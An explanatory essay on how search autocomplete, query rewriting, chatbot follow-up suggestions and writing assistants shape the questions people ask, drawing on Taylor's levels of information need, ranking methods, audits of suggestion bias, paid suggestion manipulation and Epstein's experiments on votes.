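# How autocomplete, query rewriting and AI writing assistants shape the questions people ask

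## From a vague need to a worded question

To look something up with a computer, people have to put what they want to know into words, and software now takes part in that step. Search engines suggest ways to finish a query as people type it. Programs also replace people's words with others before running a search, mostly without showing them the change. Chatbots suggest a next question after answering one. Writing assistants similarly suggest text as people write down their views in an email or document. Each of these can affect what people ask, and therefore what they read and believe.

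Many people now word their questions this way. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August, and *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "asking", meaning seeking information or clarification, as the largest category of use outside work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that AI Mode, the part of Google Search that replies in conversation, had more than 1 billion monthly users.

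### Taylor's four levels

Librarians were studying how people word questions well before search boxes existed. Researchers still cite Robert S. Taylor's 1968 paper, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*. Taylor taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians in specialist libraries, whose job was to find out what the person at the desk wanted. Taylor wrote that people seldom ask for what they want at first. For example, one request for a directory address led to a search on molds. Someone who asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* needed material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation, and someone who asked whether a certain place existed was looking for rat repellents.

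Taylor accounted for the gap with four levels of information need. Applied to a person who is wondering whether to become vegan, they run roughly like this:

1. The *visceral need* is an actual but unexpressed need for information, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The person feels uneasy about dinner and could not say why.
2. The *conscious need* is a description, inside the person's head, of an ill-defined area of indecision. Taylor expected it to ramble: something about animals, something about the climate, a worry about iron, a partner who does the cooking.
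3. The *formalized need* is a qualified and rational statement of the question. "Should I become vegan, given that I have been anaemic before?"
4. The *compromised need* is the question as the person presents it to the system, recast to suit what they expect the system to deliver. They type "vegan diet iron deficiency".

The levels are a vocabulary, not an experimental result. Taylor adopted them from earlier work, described them as "convenient points along a continuum", and wrote that nobody had quantitative data on how librarians and inquirers work out a question together. The scheme is still useful because it separates the query (the words sent to the search engine or chatbot) from the need behind it. For example, two people can type "vegan diet iron deficiency" for different reasons.

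A person's need can also change as they search. Taylor asked about twenty undergraduates at Lehigh University to write down how they searched for something they wanted to know. One student first asked how a particular amplifier in a particular memory unit worked, ran out of sources, and changed the question to how one analyses that type of amplifier in general. This was an uncontrolled class exercise, as Taylor said, but most people will recognise the experience. It also illustrates Taylor's distinction between a command, in which a person requests a specific item they already assume will do, and a question, in which they describe an area of doubt and remain open to negotiation.

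A good reference librarian, on this account, works backwards from the compromised need to the formalized or even the conscious one, mostly by asking why the person wants to know, and only then turns that into a search. Librarians also changed people's questions while helping with them, long before computers did. One librarian told Taylor that "we redefine the problem to match the search strategy". Another compared the exchange to a game of chess, and Taylor observed that only the librarian knows the rules.

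### Where software enters

Autocomplete, the list of suggested endings in a search box, appears while the person is still typing, somewhere between the conscious need and the compromised one. In *From Tool to Teacher*, Elsweiler (2026) gives the example of someone who wonders "Should I embrace veganism?" and sees completions such as "why veganism is bad" and "why vegans are wrong". These completions are Elsweiler's illustrations, not recorded search engine output, but they are plausible because completions draw on what other people have searched for, and someone who has typed "why vegan" could see either.

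Taylor thought a future system should show the inquirer alternatives and specify what each one means and where it leads. Autocomplete shows alternatives but, as Elsweiler points out, gives no explanation or feedback. A person who sees "why veganism is bad" doesn't learn why it is on the list or what sort of page it leads to.

After the person presses enter, the system may rewrite the query, replacing or expanding its words before it searches. In query fan-out, a form of rewriting, the system turns one question into several searches and merges the results into one answer. A question about going vegan might turn into separate searches on nutrition, animal ethics and emissions. Taylor's librarians did this too, and he wrote of constructing a whole set of compromised questions from one need. But unlike a search user, an inquirer at a desk could hear the librarian doing it and object.

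Some chatbots ask a clarifying question before they search. In Elsweiler's example, a system responds to "Is veganism good?" by asking whether the person means for the environment, for health or for animals. This is the current feature closest to the reference interview, and Taylor anticipated it too. He suggested that ELIZA, an early conversation program, might ask people what they intended to do with the information, and that having to reply could help them even if the program could do little with the reply. But someone whose real worry is the cost, or the partner who cooks, has to notice that the three options omit their concern and bring it up. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also reports that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still contains unresolved problems.

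Follow-up suggestions appear after the answer and propose a next question or step. If people's needs change as they take in information, these suggestions appear while the next question is forming. For example, if someone asks whether to become vegan and the assistant offers a seven-day vegan meal plan, the conversation moves from whether to become vegan to how to do it.

Inline suggestions are pieces of text that a writing assistant shows at the cursor, for the writer to accept, edit or ignore. Suppose someone writes to a friend, "I've been thinking about going vegan because", and the assistant suggests "it's better for the planet". The person isn't searching for anything, but people often work out what they think while writing, so the suggested reason may become one of their own and then shape what they look up next.

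In practice, one of these encounters can follow another. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied a panel of people in the United States and Great Britain who had agreed to let software log their browsing in February 2026. In 18.3% of sessions that included a chatbot, the other web activity came only before the chatbot; in 10.5% it came only after. For conventional search by the same people, the pattern was reversed, with 9.2% before and 17.9% after. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a commercial firm. They logged the timing of events but not the text, so they cannot say whether the earlier pages shaped the later prompts or even dealt with the same subject. The order does make such influence possible. By the time our would-be vegan consults a chatbot, a search box and several web pages may already have shaped the question.

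### Question, wording and answer

Framing a question means settling which options are open, what would count as a reason, and what is taken for granted. This happens in the framing stage of an inquiry or decision, before anyone judges an answer. For example, "Should I become vegan?" is about one person's life and leaves the answer open, while "Why veganism is bad" assumes that veganism is bad and leaves only the reasons to be found.

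It is easy to run together three effects that software can have at this point.

- It can change which question the person asks. Someone who wanted to know whether to become vegan, and who picks "why veganism is bad", has asked something else. Even a perfect list of drawbacks would not settle what they set out to settle.
- It can change the wording and leave the question alone. "Is it ok for your body to never have meat or milk" and "health effects of a vegan diet" ask the same thing, and one good answer would serve for both. The two may still bring up different pages.
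- It can change the answer. Two people send the same query in the same words and get different replies, because one system ranks its results differently or its model leans a certain way.

A rough way to tell the first two apart is to ask whether a complete and correct answer to the new query would also answer the old one. Some cases are awkward, such as "vegan diet health risks", which looks like a tidier version of "is a vegan diet healthy" but leaves out the benefits.

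The effects also influence one another, since a new question normally brings a new answer. If an experiment measures only what people believe at the end, researchers cannot tell which effect was responsible. The people themselves cannot easily tell either, because they check an answer against the question they asked. An accurate list of arguments against veganism is a good answer to "why veganism is bad", so the person who asked has no reason to reject it. An override rate (the share of AI outputs that people reject or change) can therefore miss the influence altogether.

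Changing a question can help the person asking it, as it did for the Lehigh student with the amplifier. In other cases, a suggestion may not change the question at all. Someone who clicks on "why veganism is bad" may have already read the case in favour and want the other side, so the completion only saved them some typing. The click looks the same whether or not the suggestion changed the question, so to find an effect, a researcher needs some idea of what the person would have asked without it.

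For years Google claimed only that autocomplete saved people typing. It wrote in 2018 that the feature exists to complete searches people already intend, "not to suggest new types of searches", and it called the completions predictions for that reason. In another post it described the feature as a way to finish "the query you already had in mind". If Taylor is right, people often don't have a query in mind yet, only an area of indecision, and the first acceptable wording they come across may settle it. Companies have since become more open about working at this earlier stage. In *A new era for AI Search*, from May 2026, Google presents a new search box that helps people formulate the question itself. In its August post, OpenAI tells advertisers that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". Both are marketing texts, so they are evidence of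 the companies' aims, not of what happens to users.

### Why people want the help

The simplest benefit of autocomplete is less typing. In a 2018 post, Google estimated that it cuts typing by about 25 percent on average and saves more than 200 years of typing time a day across all users. These are the company's own estimates, and they are old, but the appeal of typing less on a phone is obvious.

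Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20, so a system that matches words literally will often miss what someone is looking for. Someone who types "not eating animal stuff" may never find the pages about plant-based diets. With a completion that contains the usual term, they find those pages and learn the term for next time.

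People can also struggle to start. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people who put health questions to chatbots, 8 of 15 participants said the blank input box left them unsure how to frame their prompt and how much to disclose. Six coped by typing every relevant symptom they could think of into one long message. But writing more does not necessarily help. *Helping the Helper* (2026) examined older adults' requests for technical support. The median request ran to 65 words and the longest to 223, yet the most common problem was still missing information, such as the type of device or the name of the application. The person asking often does not know which details matter, but the helper does, which is why the researchers then used language models to reformulate the requests.

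Chatbots have made this harder in one respect. A person with a list of search results can work out what they want by browsing, perhaps opening a page on vegan nutrition and another on farming and noticing which one holds their interest. A chatbot returns a single synthesised answer, and *ConSearcher* (2026) argues that this shifts filtering from browsing to wording the query. People do seem to write more, since queries in AI Mode are three times as long as traditional searches, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. If the answer depends more on the prompt, then help with wording the prompt matters more, and so does any influence that help has on what people ask.

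People also value suggestions they do not take. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested a system that lets health professionals query clinical databases in ordinary language. Participants often named the suggested follow-up questions as a strength, but they accepted only 32.8% of the proposed follow-up tasks in their next turn. Many of the proposals were simple next steps, such as adding a condition to the query, and did not reflect the wider purpose of the search. Some participants liked having examples of additional questions to consider, a benefit that acceptance rates do not capture. They would also not reflect a new doubt in someone who reads the suggestion "why veganism is bad" but types their own question instead.

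## How autocomplete chooses what to suggest

A search engine takes four steps to suggest a query such as "why veganism is bad". It collects past queries that begin with the letters the person has typed. It ranks them by how likely the person is to search for each one, based on the time, the person's location and their earlier searches. It then removes queries that break its policies and shows the top few that remain, usually no more than ten.

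### Collecting and ranking past queries

The simplest way to rank is *most popular completion*, which puts the query that people have searched for most often at the top. Write $C(p)$ for the set of logged queries that begin with the prefix $p$, and $f(q)$ for the number of times the query $q$ occurs in the log. The score of $q$ is then

$$\hat{P}(q \mid p) = \frac{f(q)}{\sum_{q' \in C(p)} f(q')}$$

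This is the share of past searches beginning with $p$ that were $q$. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) describes the rule as a maximum likelihood estimate, which uses this share as the best guess at the probability that the next person wants $q$.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 searches beginning "why vegan": 500 for "why vegans don't eat honey", 300 for "why veganism is bad" and 200 for "why veganism is growing". After "why vegan", the honey question comes first with a score of 0.5. Typing "ism" rules it out, and "why veganism is bad" moves to the top with 300 of the 500 remaining searches, or 0.6, even though the person has expressed no view of veganism.

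Most popular completion cannot suggest anything when nobody has typed the prefix before. *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020) describes one remedy, which is to complete only the last word with common endings and then put the earlier words back in front. Google does something similar with long queries. In its example, few people search for "the name of the thing at the front" of any particular object, but many search for "the front of a ship" or "the front of a boat", so the system can offer those endings. Google also uses word patterns from across the web for some words and phrases. It says its predictions reflect real searches, and their parts do, but the whole question may be one that nobody has asked before.

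Rankers can also adjust a suggestion's score for recency, location and earlier searches. One method, which *Query Auto Completion for Math Formula Search* (2019) includes in its overview, takes a weighted average of a query's overall popularity and how recently people have searched for it. On the night of a big win, this could move a query about that basketball game above the team's name. Google shows different completions of "driving test" in California and Ontario. Earlier searches help most when the person has typed very little. *Session-Aware Query Auto-completion using Extreme Multi-label Ranking* (2020) found that models using the previous queries in a session did better than ranking by frequency alone for prefixes of up to six characters. If someone has just looked up anaemia and types "veg", such a model can use the earlier search as well as the three letters.

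*Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) tested how well plain frequency ranking predicts what people go on to search for. It used a 2006 log from the search engine AOL, with 3.3 million unique queries for training and 952 for testing. Predictions were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right query tops the list, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. The average was 0.135 after three letters and 0.271 after one word, so the right query came first in at most 13.5% of cases after three letters. Modern systems surely do better, but even when a list of ten suggestions includes the right query, the user also sees nine others.

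The definition of a correct suggestion is also a problem. *AmazonQAC* (2024), a dataset for training and testing autocomplete, defines the task as placing the user's "intended final search term" as high as possible in the list of suggestions. In practice, the intended search is whichever one the person sent. If someone starts typing with one question in mind but picks a more interesting suggestion, that suggestion counts as a correct prediction.

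### What the filter removes

Google filters predictions in two stages. Automated systems try to catch those that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that lead to such content. They also hold back predictions unlikely to return much reliable material, such as rumours after a news event. Enforcement teams then remove violations that got through, along with close variants. Users can report a prediction, though Google says it may keep it.

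Some of the rules apply only to autocomplete:

- On elections, no prediction may be open to interpretation as a position for or against a political figure or party, or as a claim about the integrity of the electoral process or participation in it.
- On health, Google bars predictions about potentially hazardous medical claims.
- On named people, it bars disparaging or sensitive terms, including ones that expose private information.
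- On serious malevolent acts, it bars accusations against individuals or groups that lack well-established or expert support.

Google may make exceptions for educational, historical or scientific content, among other things.

The same wording can therefore pass or fail depending on its subject. A completion asking why a certain political party is bad would break the elections rule, while "why veganism is bad" doesn't obviously break any rule. Someone who sees loaded completions about diets but none about parties might think that people search for politics more neutrally, when the difference could come entirely from the filter. Google accepts some over-blocking, particularly with names, reasoning that people can still type whatever they like and that the policies don't affect search results.

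### Suggestions that a language model writes

Language models can now write the list of suggestions instead of choosing from past queries. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), nearly all at Apple, describe such a system for app search in *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion*. It retrieves past queries and matching apps, and a language model then writes the whole list at once. For "apps take me to the moo", where the log of past queries may contain nothing suitable, it suggests virtual-reality simulations and space exploration apps.

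The researchers trained the model to raise a weighted sum of six scores, which measure relevance, safety, diversity, engagement, whether a suggestion returns any results, and whether it follows from the retrieved material. The engagement score comes from past conversion rates, and the team sets the weights partly according to "specific business needs". In a live test on 10% of traffic, people typed 5.44% fewer keystrokes and accepted suggestions 3.46% more often. Better guesses about what people want would raise the acceptance rate, but so would more tempting suggestions, and these two figures are not enough to tell which caused the increase.

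Google's search box of May 2026, which is meant to help people formulate a question, moves in the same direction, though Google gives far less technical detail. Google writes that the box's suggestions "go beyond autocomplete". The box expands for long descriptions and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs. A TechRadar reporter who watched the demonstration video saw AI-powered query suggestions in place of basic autocomplete. Google began introducing the box that month wherever AI Mode was available.

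The company has told the public which factors the older autocomplete considers and which policies it applies, but not how much weight each factor gets or how many predictions the filter removes. It announced only the purpose of the new box. It did not explain how the model produces suggestions, what it trained the model to achieve, whether somebody must have searched for a question before it can appear, or whether the autocomplete policies apply. In March 2026, the help page listing those policies described the earlier feature. Users know that other people have asked something like a completion taken from a log, but they may not know even that about a generated suggestion.

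In August, Google confirmed a limited test of buttons beneath the search box for creating images, asking about files and brainstorming (Schwartz, 2026, *Google confirms testing new buttons on home page*). In October, *Google AI Overviews Query Refinement Bubbles* (Schwartz, 2026) described a test of clickable refinements above the AI-written summary on the results page. Clicking one opens AI Mode for the refined search and leaves the original query unchanged.

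### How the list feeds its own data

Suppose 30% of people take whichever completion comes first, and the rest split evenly between completions A and B. If A comes first, it gets those 30 people in every 100 plus half of the other 70, for a total of 65, and B gets 35. The log then contains almost twice as many searches for A as for B, so a ranker trained on it will keep A on top. If B had started in first place, perhaps because of a week of news coverage, B would have led by the same margin.

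Under these assumptions the gap doesn't keep growing. A comes first again in the next round, and the split is again 65 to 35. But the loop protects whichever completion is ahead. If a share $s$ of people really prefer A, and a share $d$ take the first entry regardless, then A's share of the log while it is on top is

$$d + (1-d)s$$

With $d = 0.3$, this stays above one half as long as $s$ is above about 29%. So a question that only 30% of people prefer can hold first place over one that 70% prefer, by 51 to 49. The gap could widen if B drops off the list, or if seeing A makes more people curious about A.

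The tendency to choose higher entries is called position bias, and *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) identifies it as the most prominent driver of feedback loops in ranking systems. To correct for it in the example, engineers could show B first to a random half of users. A's share would be 65% where A is first and 35% where B is first, and the 30-point difference is the share of people who follow the order. The remaining users choose A and B equally often. *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion* (2022) builds a correction for position into autocomplete itself. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) reports a live test of one in a shopping ranker, where use of less popular items rose by 5.7% with no loss of engagement or revenue. Google does not mention such a correction in its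 public explanations of autocomplete, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the feedback loop is there.

News coverage can also create a feedback loop. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google over completions that linked her name with prostitution. The coverage led more people to search for those terms and click on them, as Haak and Schaer (2022) recount in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*.

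Hiemstra cites an analysis by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz of searches before and after Google removed the completion "are Jews evil" in 2016. People asked about 10% fewer such questions in the twelve months after the removal than in the twelve months before. If the removal caused the whole drop, roughly a tenth of those searches had depended on the suggestion. But the analysis had no comparison group, and interest may have changed for other reasons.

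Hiemstra proposed taking completions from the clickable text of web links, so that suggestions would not depend on searchers' choices. In the AOL test, link text did better than the query log once people had typed two words (0.415 against 0.354) but worse on shorter prefixes. Hiemstra acknowledges that people can manipulate links too.

### What audits have found

Researchers outside the search companies have no access to the logs, so they send a search engine many partial queries, record the suggestions and look for patterns. Several teams have done this with the names of German politicians. They group the suggested words by meaning, usually into politics, places and personal matters, and test whether the mix differs by the politician's gender, age or party.

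Studies of search suggestions for politicians have produced conflicting results on gender. Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions*, collected suggestions for 629 members of parliament from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, twice a day for four months in 2017. The share of personal suggestions was 2.4 percentage points lower for men than for women, and the share of political suggestions did not differ significantly. Haak and Schaer (2026, first published in 2021), in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, extended the collection to 34 months and gave more weight to suggestions near the top of the list, where people are more likely to see them. A suggestion in tenth place counted 29% as much as one in first. On this measure, political suggestions scored 0.70 for men and 0.49 for women, and they appeared about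 one rank lower for women.

Haak and Schaer then collected suggestions recursively. They entered 55 names into Google, added each letter of the alphabet to each name, fed the resulting suggestions back in as new queries, and continued to a depth of eight. Over two days in February 2022, they collected 21,407 suggestions. This time women had more political suggestions than men. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), in a small sample and among many comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. It could also be real, since this audit included longer phrases and suggestions that a user would reach only after several clicks. Either way, whether autocomplete shows women politicians in less political terms depends on how the suggestions are counted.

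Differences by party are similarly modest. In the data of Bonart and colleagues, the share of personal suggestions was about 4 points higher for Green politicians than for those from the centre-right CDU, and nearly 6 points higher for those from the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party. Gender, age, party and home state together explained only about 6% of the variation between politicians. The recursive audit also found fewer political suggestions for CSU politicians, but the difference was again barely significant.

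In a larger audit covering the rest of Europe, *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024) gathered 46.64 million Google suggestions for 793 politicians, searching from ten countries in 2019 and 2020. To measure how much the suggestions changed from one two-week period to the next, they divided the number of suggestions common to both periods by the number that appeared in either. The result is 1 if nothing changed and 0 if everything did.

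Suggestions changed most in a politician's home country, where the score was 0.139 lower. For a list of ten, that is roughly one more suggestion replaced every two weeks. Suggestions for women also changed more than those for men, but only by 0.010 to 0.013, or less than a tenth of one suggestion. Men's lists were slightly more alike across countries. News can enter the suggestions quickly. In early June 2019, the German list for Angela Merkel included "children", "harvard" and "salary". Two weeks later, after she had visibly shaken at a public event, it included "trembles", "sick" and "parkinson". Related terms appeared in France but not in Portugal.

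Pradel and colleagues interpret changing suggestions as a sign of public interest. The Merkel case supports this, as does their finding that suggestions changed more around the 2019 European election for the parties' chosen lead candidates than for unsuccessful nominees. But this interpretation relies on suggestions reflecting what people search for, and if the feedback loop is strong, suggestions also influence those searches. The researchers could not examine Google's algorithm and acknowledge that Google may have changed it during the study.

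Audits also do not observe users. The German audits sent requests without a search history, so a signed-in person might never see the suggestions they recorded. They could not measure how many people typed a given prefix, noticed a suggestion or clicked on it. *Qbias* (2023), a collection of 671,669 suggestions on topics in the US news, treats suggestions as proxies for real queries but does not record how often people searched for them. Above all, an audit cannot show what a person would have asked without the suggestions, or whether their opinion changed afterwards. That requires experiments, including the ones on votes.

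### Planted searches

If popularity determines the ranking, people can pay to have searches planted that push a suggestion up. *Game of Missuggestions* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) examined 114 million suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo for signs of this. The researchers' software first looked for completions whose meaning didn't fit the prefix, such as the name of an obscure product after "online backup free download". It then searched for the suspicious ones, about a million in all, and checked the results. It classed 0.48% of Google's suggestions as manipulated, 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. When the researchers checked 1,000 cases by hand, about 95% were correct. Manipulated suggestions stayed on Google for an average of 34 days, compared with 63 for legitimate ones. Loans were the worst-affected category.

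The researchers also bought the service from a company that listed it at $370 a month. The company hired people around the United States to search for a chosen phrase and click through to the customer's website. Within a month, the phrase was the first suggestion. The site had received an average of 5.4 visits a day, or about 160 in total. The formula for most popular completion suggests why so few could be enough. When few people search for anything beginning with a certain prefix, a handful of extra searches makes up a large share of the total.

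Other operators generate searches without hiring anyone. One Chinese service supplied code that customers placed on their own web pages, which made every visitor's browser send searches to the search engine in the background. Some companies try to push an embarrassing suggestion down the list by paying crowdworkers to search for harmless terms, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*.

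The 0.48% is a share of the suggestions the researchers collected in 2017, not of those that people saw. Their method is also better suited to detecting advertising than propaganda, because it first looks for suggestions whose meaning doesn't match the prefix. A planted suggestion such as "why veganism is bad" would fit its prefix and probably escape detection.

### Disputes over what is on the list

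For years most complaints were about suggestions that people wanted Google to remove. In 2010 a French appeals court ordered Google to take down "arnaque" (scam) as a completion for the name of a distance-learning company. Google argued that the word came from users' searches, but the court held it responsible for the suggestions its system generates. Hiemstra describes similar cases that Google lost in Italy and Japan. Google later began filtering offensive completions for all personal names.

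On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, people noticed that Google was not completing searches about the attack. Senator Marshall (2024) asked the company why it suggested "assassination attempt on President Truman" but not the same phrase with Trump's name. Elon Musk pointed out that "President Donald" brought up Donald Duck. Critics accused Google of interfering in the election.

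Google told Fortune (2024) that it had taken no "manual action" on the predictions. It said autocomplete's protections against predictions about political violence were out of date. In a letter quoted by the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2024), Google said these protections covered "hypothetical political violence against current figures" and applied to categories of searches, not to particular events. It argued that a prediction about an attempt on Trump's life would have been inappropriate before 13 July. The group replied that nobody could think the shooting was hypothetical. Google attributed the "President Donald" problem to a separate bug, which also affected searches for other past presidents and the sitting vice president. Google began releasing fixes on 29 July, according to PolitiFact.

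The explanation fits what people saw. A rule about current figures would block Trump and let Truman through, and a filter that works by category would block the phrase even though the event had really happened. The repair was incomplete. The Associated Press found, in a fact check carried by ABC News, *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference*, that by 30 July "attempted assassination of" brought up Trump's name, but adding "tr" made it disappear again. Completed searches returned plenty of relevant results throughout. A deliberate decision is still possible, since a person blocking the phrase by hand could have produced the same gap. To tell which happened, outsiders would need the filter's rules and a record of changes to them, and Google has published neither.

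## How a different query leads to a different conclusion

Suppose someone types "why vegan", picks "why veganism is bad" from the list of suggestions, and decides an hour later not to become vegan. The suggestion caused that decision only if the person would otherwise have searched for something else, the new query returned different pages than the old one would have, and those pages changed the person's mind. The person may already have been leaning toward that decision before searching.

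Few experiments cover all three steps. Most test one step and hold the others fixed, so a large effect in one experiment is not enough to conclude that autocomplete has a similar effect.

### How often people take a suggestion

Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014), in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, studied 1.6 million queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. When people took a suggestion, 38% of the time they did so right after typing the last letter of a word. They were also more likely to take one when the next key was far from the last one on the keyboard, according to a summary in *Examining Autocompletion as a Basic Concept for Interaction with Generative AI* (2022). That looks more like saving effort than looking for ideas. But Pradel and colleagues note that people also commonly use suggestions when they are less sure what they need, and a suggestion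 could redirect these people most easily.

In the Bing logs, people used suggestions less often when they appeared lower in the list. This could reflect either good ranking or position bias. To tell the two apart, Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues recorded where people looked while they searched (*An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*). Participants concentrated on the top of the list even when the researchers had shuffled the suggestions, which points to position bias.

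Estimates of how often people use suggestions depend on whether they count searches or people. A 2020 analysis by the marketing site Backlinko estimated that people use them in about 23% of Google searches. *A Novel Combined Term Suggestion Service for Domain-Specific Digital Libraries* (2011) tested several services that suggest search terms in a specialist library. Even the most popular service was used in at most one search in seven, but about half of its users took a suggestion from it.

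None of these figures shows whether the suggestion changed the query. Testing that requires a comparison group. NTU's *Recommending What to Search* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 58,000 customers of a food delivery app in Asia. For 30 days, half of them saw AI-generated query suggestions in the search bar, and the other half had only ordinary autocomplete. Customers with the extra suggestions typed shorter, more generic queries, tried more new merchants and repeated fewer past purchases. Sales rose by 1–2%.

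In another experiment, with 72,587 shoppers, the platform filled in the search bar before they had typed anything. INFORMS's *Prepopulated Search Bars Can Significantly Boost Online Sales, According to Research* (2025) reports that a popular category raised the share of people who bought something by 10.4% over an empty bar, and a term based on the person's browsing raised it by 21%. The personalised terms also made people less likely to type their own searches. Niche terms unrelated to a person's history had little or no effect.

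These experiments are the best tests of the first step because they randomised real customers using a real search box. They show that suggestions can change what people search for and buy. The failure of the niche terms suggests that, at least in shopping, people follow only suggestions close to something they might have wanted anyway. However, dinner is a low-stakes choice, and nobody in these experiments reported an opinion.

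### Which suggestions people click

*Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results* (2018) noted that little was known about how query suggestions influence people forming political opinions. The psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a non-profit in California, have made the main attempt to find out, and call this influence the *search suggestion effect*. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017) reported four experiments on which suggestions people click. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) added a fifth, on votes. Epstein's written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *America's Digital Shield* (2023), includes a longer paper on all five, and the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published a version of that paper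 in 2024.

In June 2016 a YouTube video claimed that Google was hiding negative suggestions about Hillary Clinton, then running for president. In screenshots from that August, "hillary clinton is" brought up a string of insults on Yahoo and Bing but only "winning" and "awesome" on Google. Google denied favouring any candidate and cited its rule against disparaging predictions about named people. Epstein and colleagues replied that exceptions to this rule were easy to find, and set out to measure what effect such a difference could have.

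In the first experiment, 609 people in the United States imagined that they had googled one of the 2016 vice-presidential candidates, Tim Kaine or Mike Pence, and chose from four suggestions or typed their own. For each candidate, one list included "scandal" and a matching list had "office" in the same position. "Scandal" drew 41.6% of choices, about twice the share expected by chance with five options, and 5.8 times as many as "office". Among undecided voters, it drew 14.8 times as many. Liberals chose "Pence scandal" 53.7% of the time and "Kaine scandal" 22.4%. Conservatives leaned the other way, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

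The ratio of 14.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because few voters are curious about a candidate's office. In the second experiment, with 1,126 people, the position of "scandal" in the list varied. People chose it about as often, 45.0% of the time, but the ratio to the control suggestion fell to 2.6. "Scandal" did best at the top of the list.

The third experiment replaced the candidates with single words from a database that rates how pleasant words are. The 542 participants chose "suicide" 45% of the time, against an average of 10% for milder words that were about as common and as arousing. In the fourth experiment, 302 people saw lists of two, four or eight suggestions, each with one negative word, either "racism" or "execution". They chose the negative word 51% of the time from lists of two, 39% from lists of four and 23% from lists of eight. Longer lists made them slightly more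 likely to choose any suggestion rather than type their own words, with the share rising from 70% for lists of two to 75% for four and 84% for eight.

In Epstein's figures, two suggestions worked better than four at getting people to click the negative one. The figures therefore don't support Epstein's conclusion that four is the best number for steering people, which the paper reaches by rescaling both trends to their own maximum and finding where they overlap. Epstein points out that Google showed four suggestions on computers from 2010 to 2017. The position effect is also less certain than the earlier experiments suggest. In the first slot of an eight-item list, the negative word drew only 8% of choices, less than its average across all slots.

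The basic finding is more solid. In all four experiments, people picked a negative suggestion more often than they would have by chance. Someone deciding how to vote has a good reason to ask about a scandal, so this choice doesn't make them gullible. The participants were answering a questionnaire and had plenty of time to read every option, while people using a real search box may see a list for only a fraction of a second.

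### From a click to a vote

The fifth experiment used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. The participants were Americans, and the researchers excluded anyone who knew much about Australian politics. Each person read a short biography of both candidates, said how they would vote, and spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock version of Google. Then they said again how they would vote.

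Some participants went straight to the search results. The others saw one candidate's name in the search bar and had to click one of four suggestions before seeing the results. Everyone could reach the same 30 real web pages, in one of two orders. Pages favouring the named candidate came first after a positive suggestion, and pages favouring the opponent came first after a negative one.

The order of the pages matters because of an earlier finding by Epstein and Robertson (2015), the *search engine manipulation effect*: undecided people shift towards the candidate whose favourable pages rank highest. The experiment measured the shift as

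$$\text{VMP} = \frac{p' - p}{p} \times 100$$

where $p$ is the number of people voting for the favoured candidate before the search and $p'$ the number afterwards. (VMP stands for *vote manipulation power*.) If 50 people in 100 support a candidate at first and 67 do so afterwards, the VMP is 34%, although the net change is 17 people.

| Suggestions shown | Shift, 2018 paper (661 people) | Shift, 2023 paper (340 people) |
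|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 39.6% |
| Four positive | 35.6% | 48.9% |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% | −7.5% |
| Four negative | −43.4% | −40.5% |

In both papers, a single negative suggestion drew more than 40% of the clicks and sent nearly half of the group to pages favouring the opponent, and the effects on the two halves roughly cancelled out. The papers may describe separate runs of the experiment. Epstein and colleagues say they submitted their summary on 19 September 2017, the day data collection began according to the 2023 paper. That paper's main text does not explain how the two samples are related.

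People who saw no suggestions shifted about as much as people who saw four positive ones, so the suggestions had no visible persuasive effect of their own. They determined which ordering of results a person saw, and that ordering changed the person's views.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers built in the link between query and results. On a real search engine, a search for "Abbott scandal" might return news reports, rebuttals and old gossip, and the top pages might not favour Gillard. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) compared neutral and negative queries about LGBTIQ+ topics in Germany, France and the UK. The negative wording had a relatively minor effect on the political orientation of results on Google and Bing, and a larger effect on two smaller engines, Yandex and Mojeek. Political orientation is a rough measure, since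 two pages with the same politics can still differ on a candidate. But the audit gives no reason to expect the complete reversal that participants got in the experiment.

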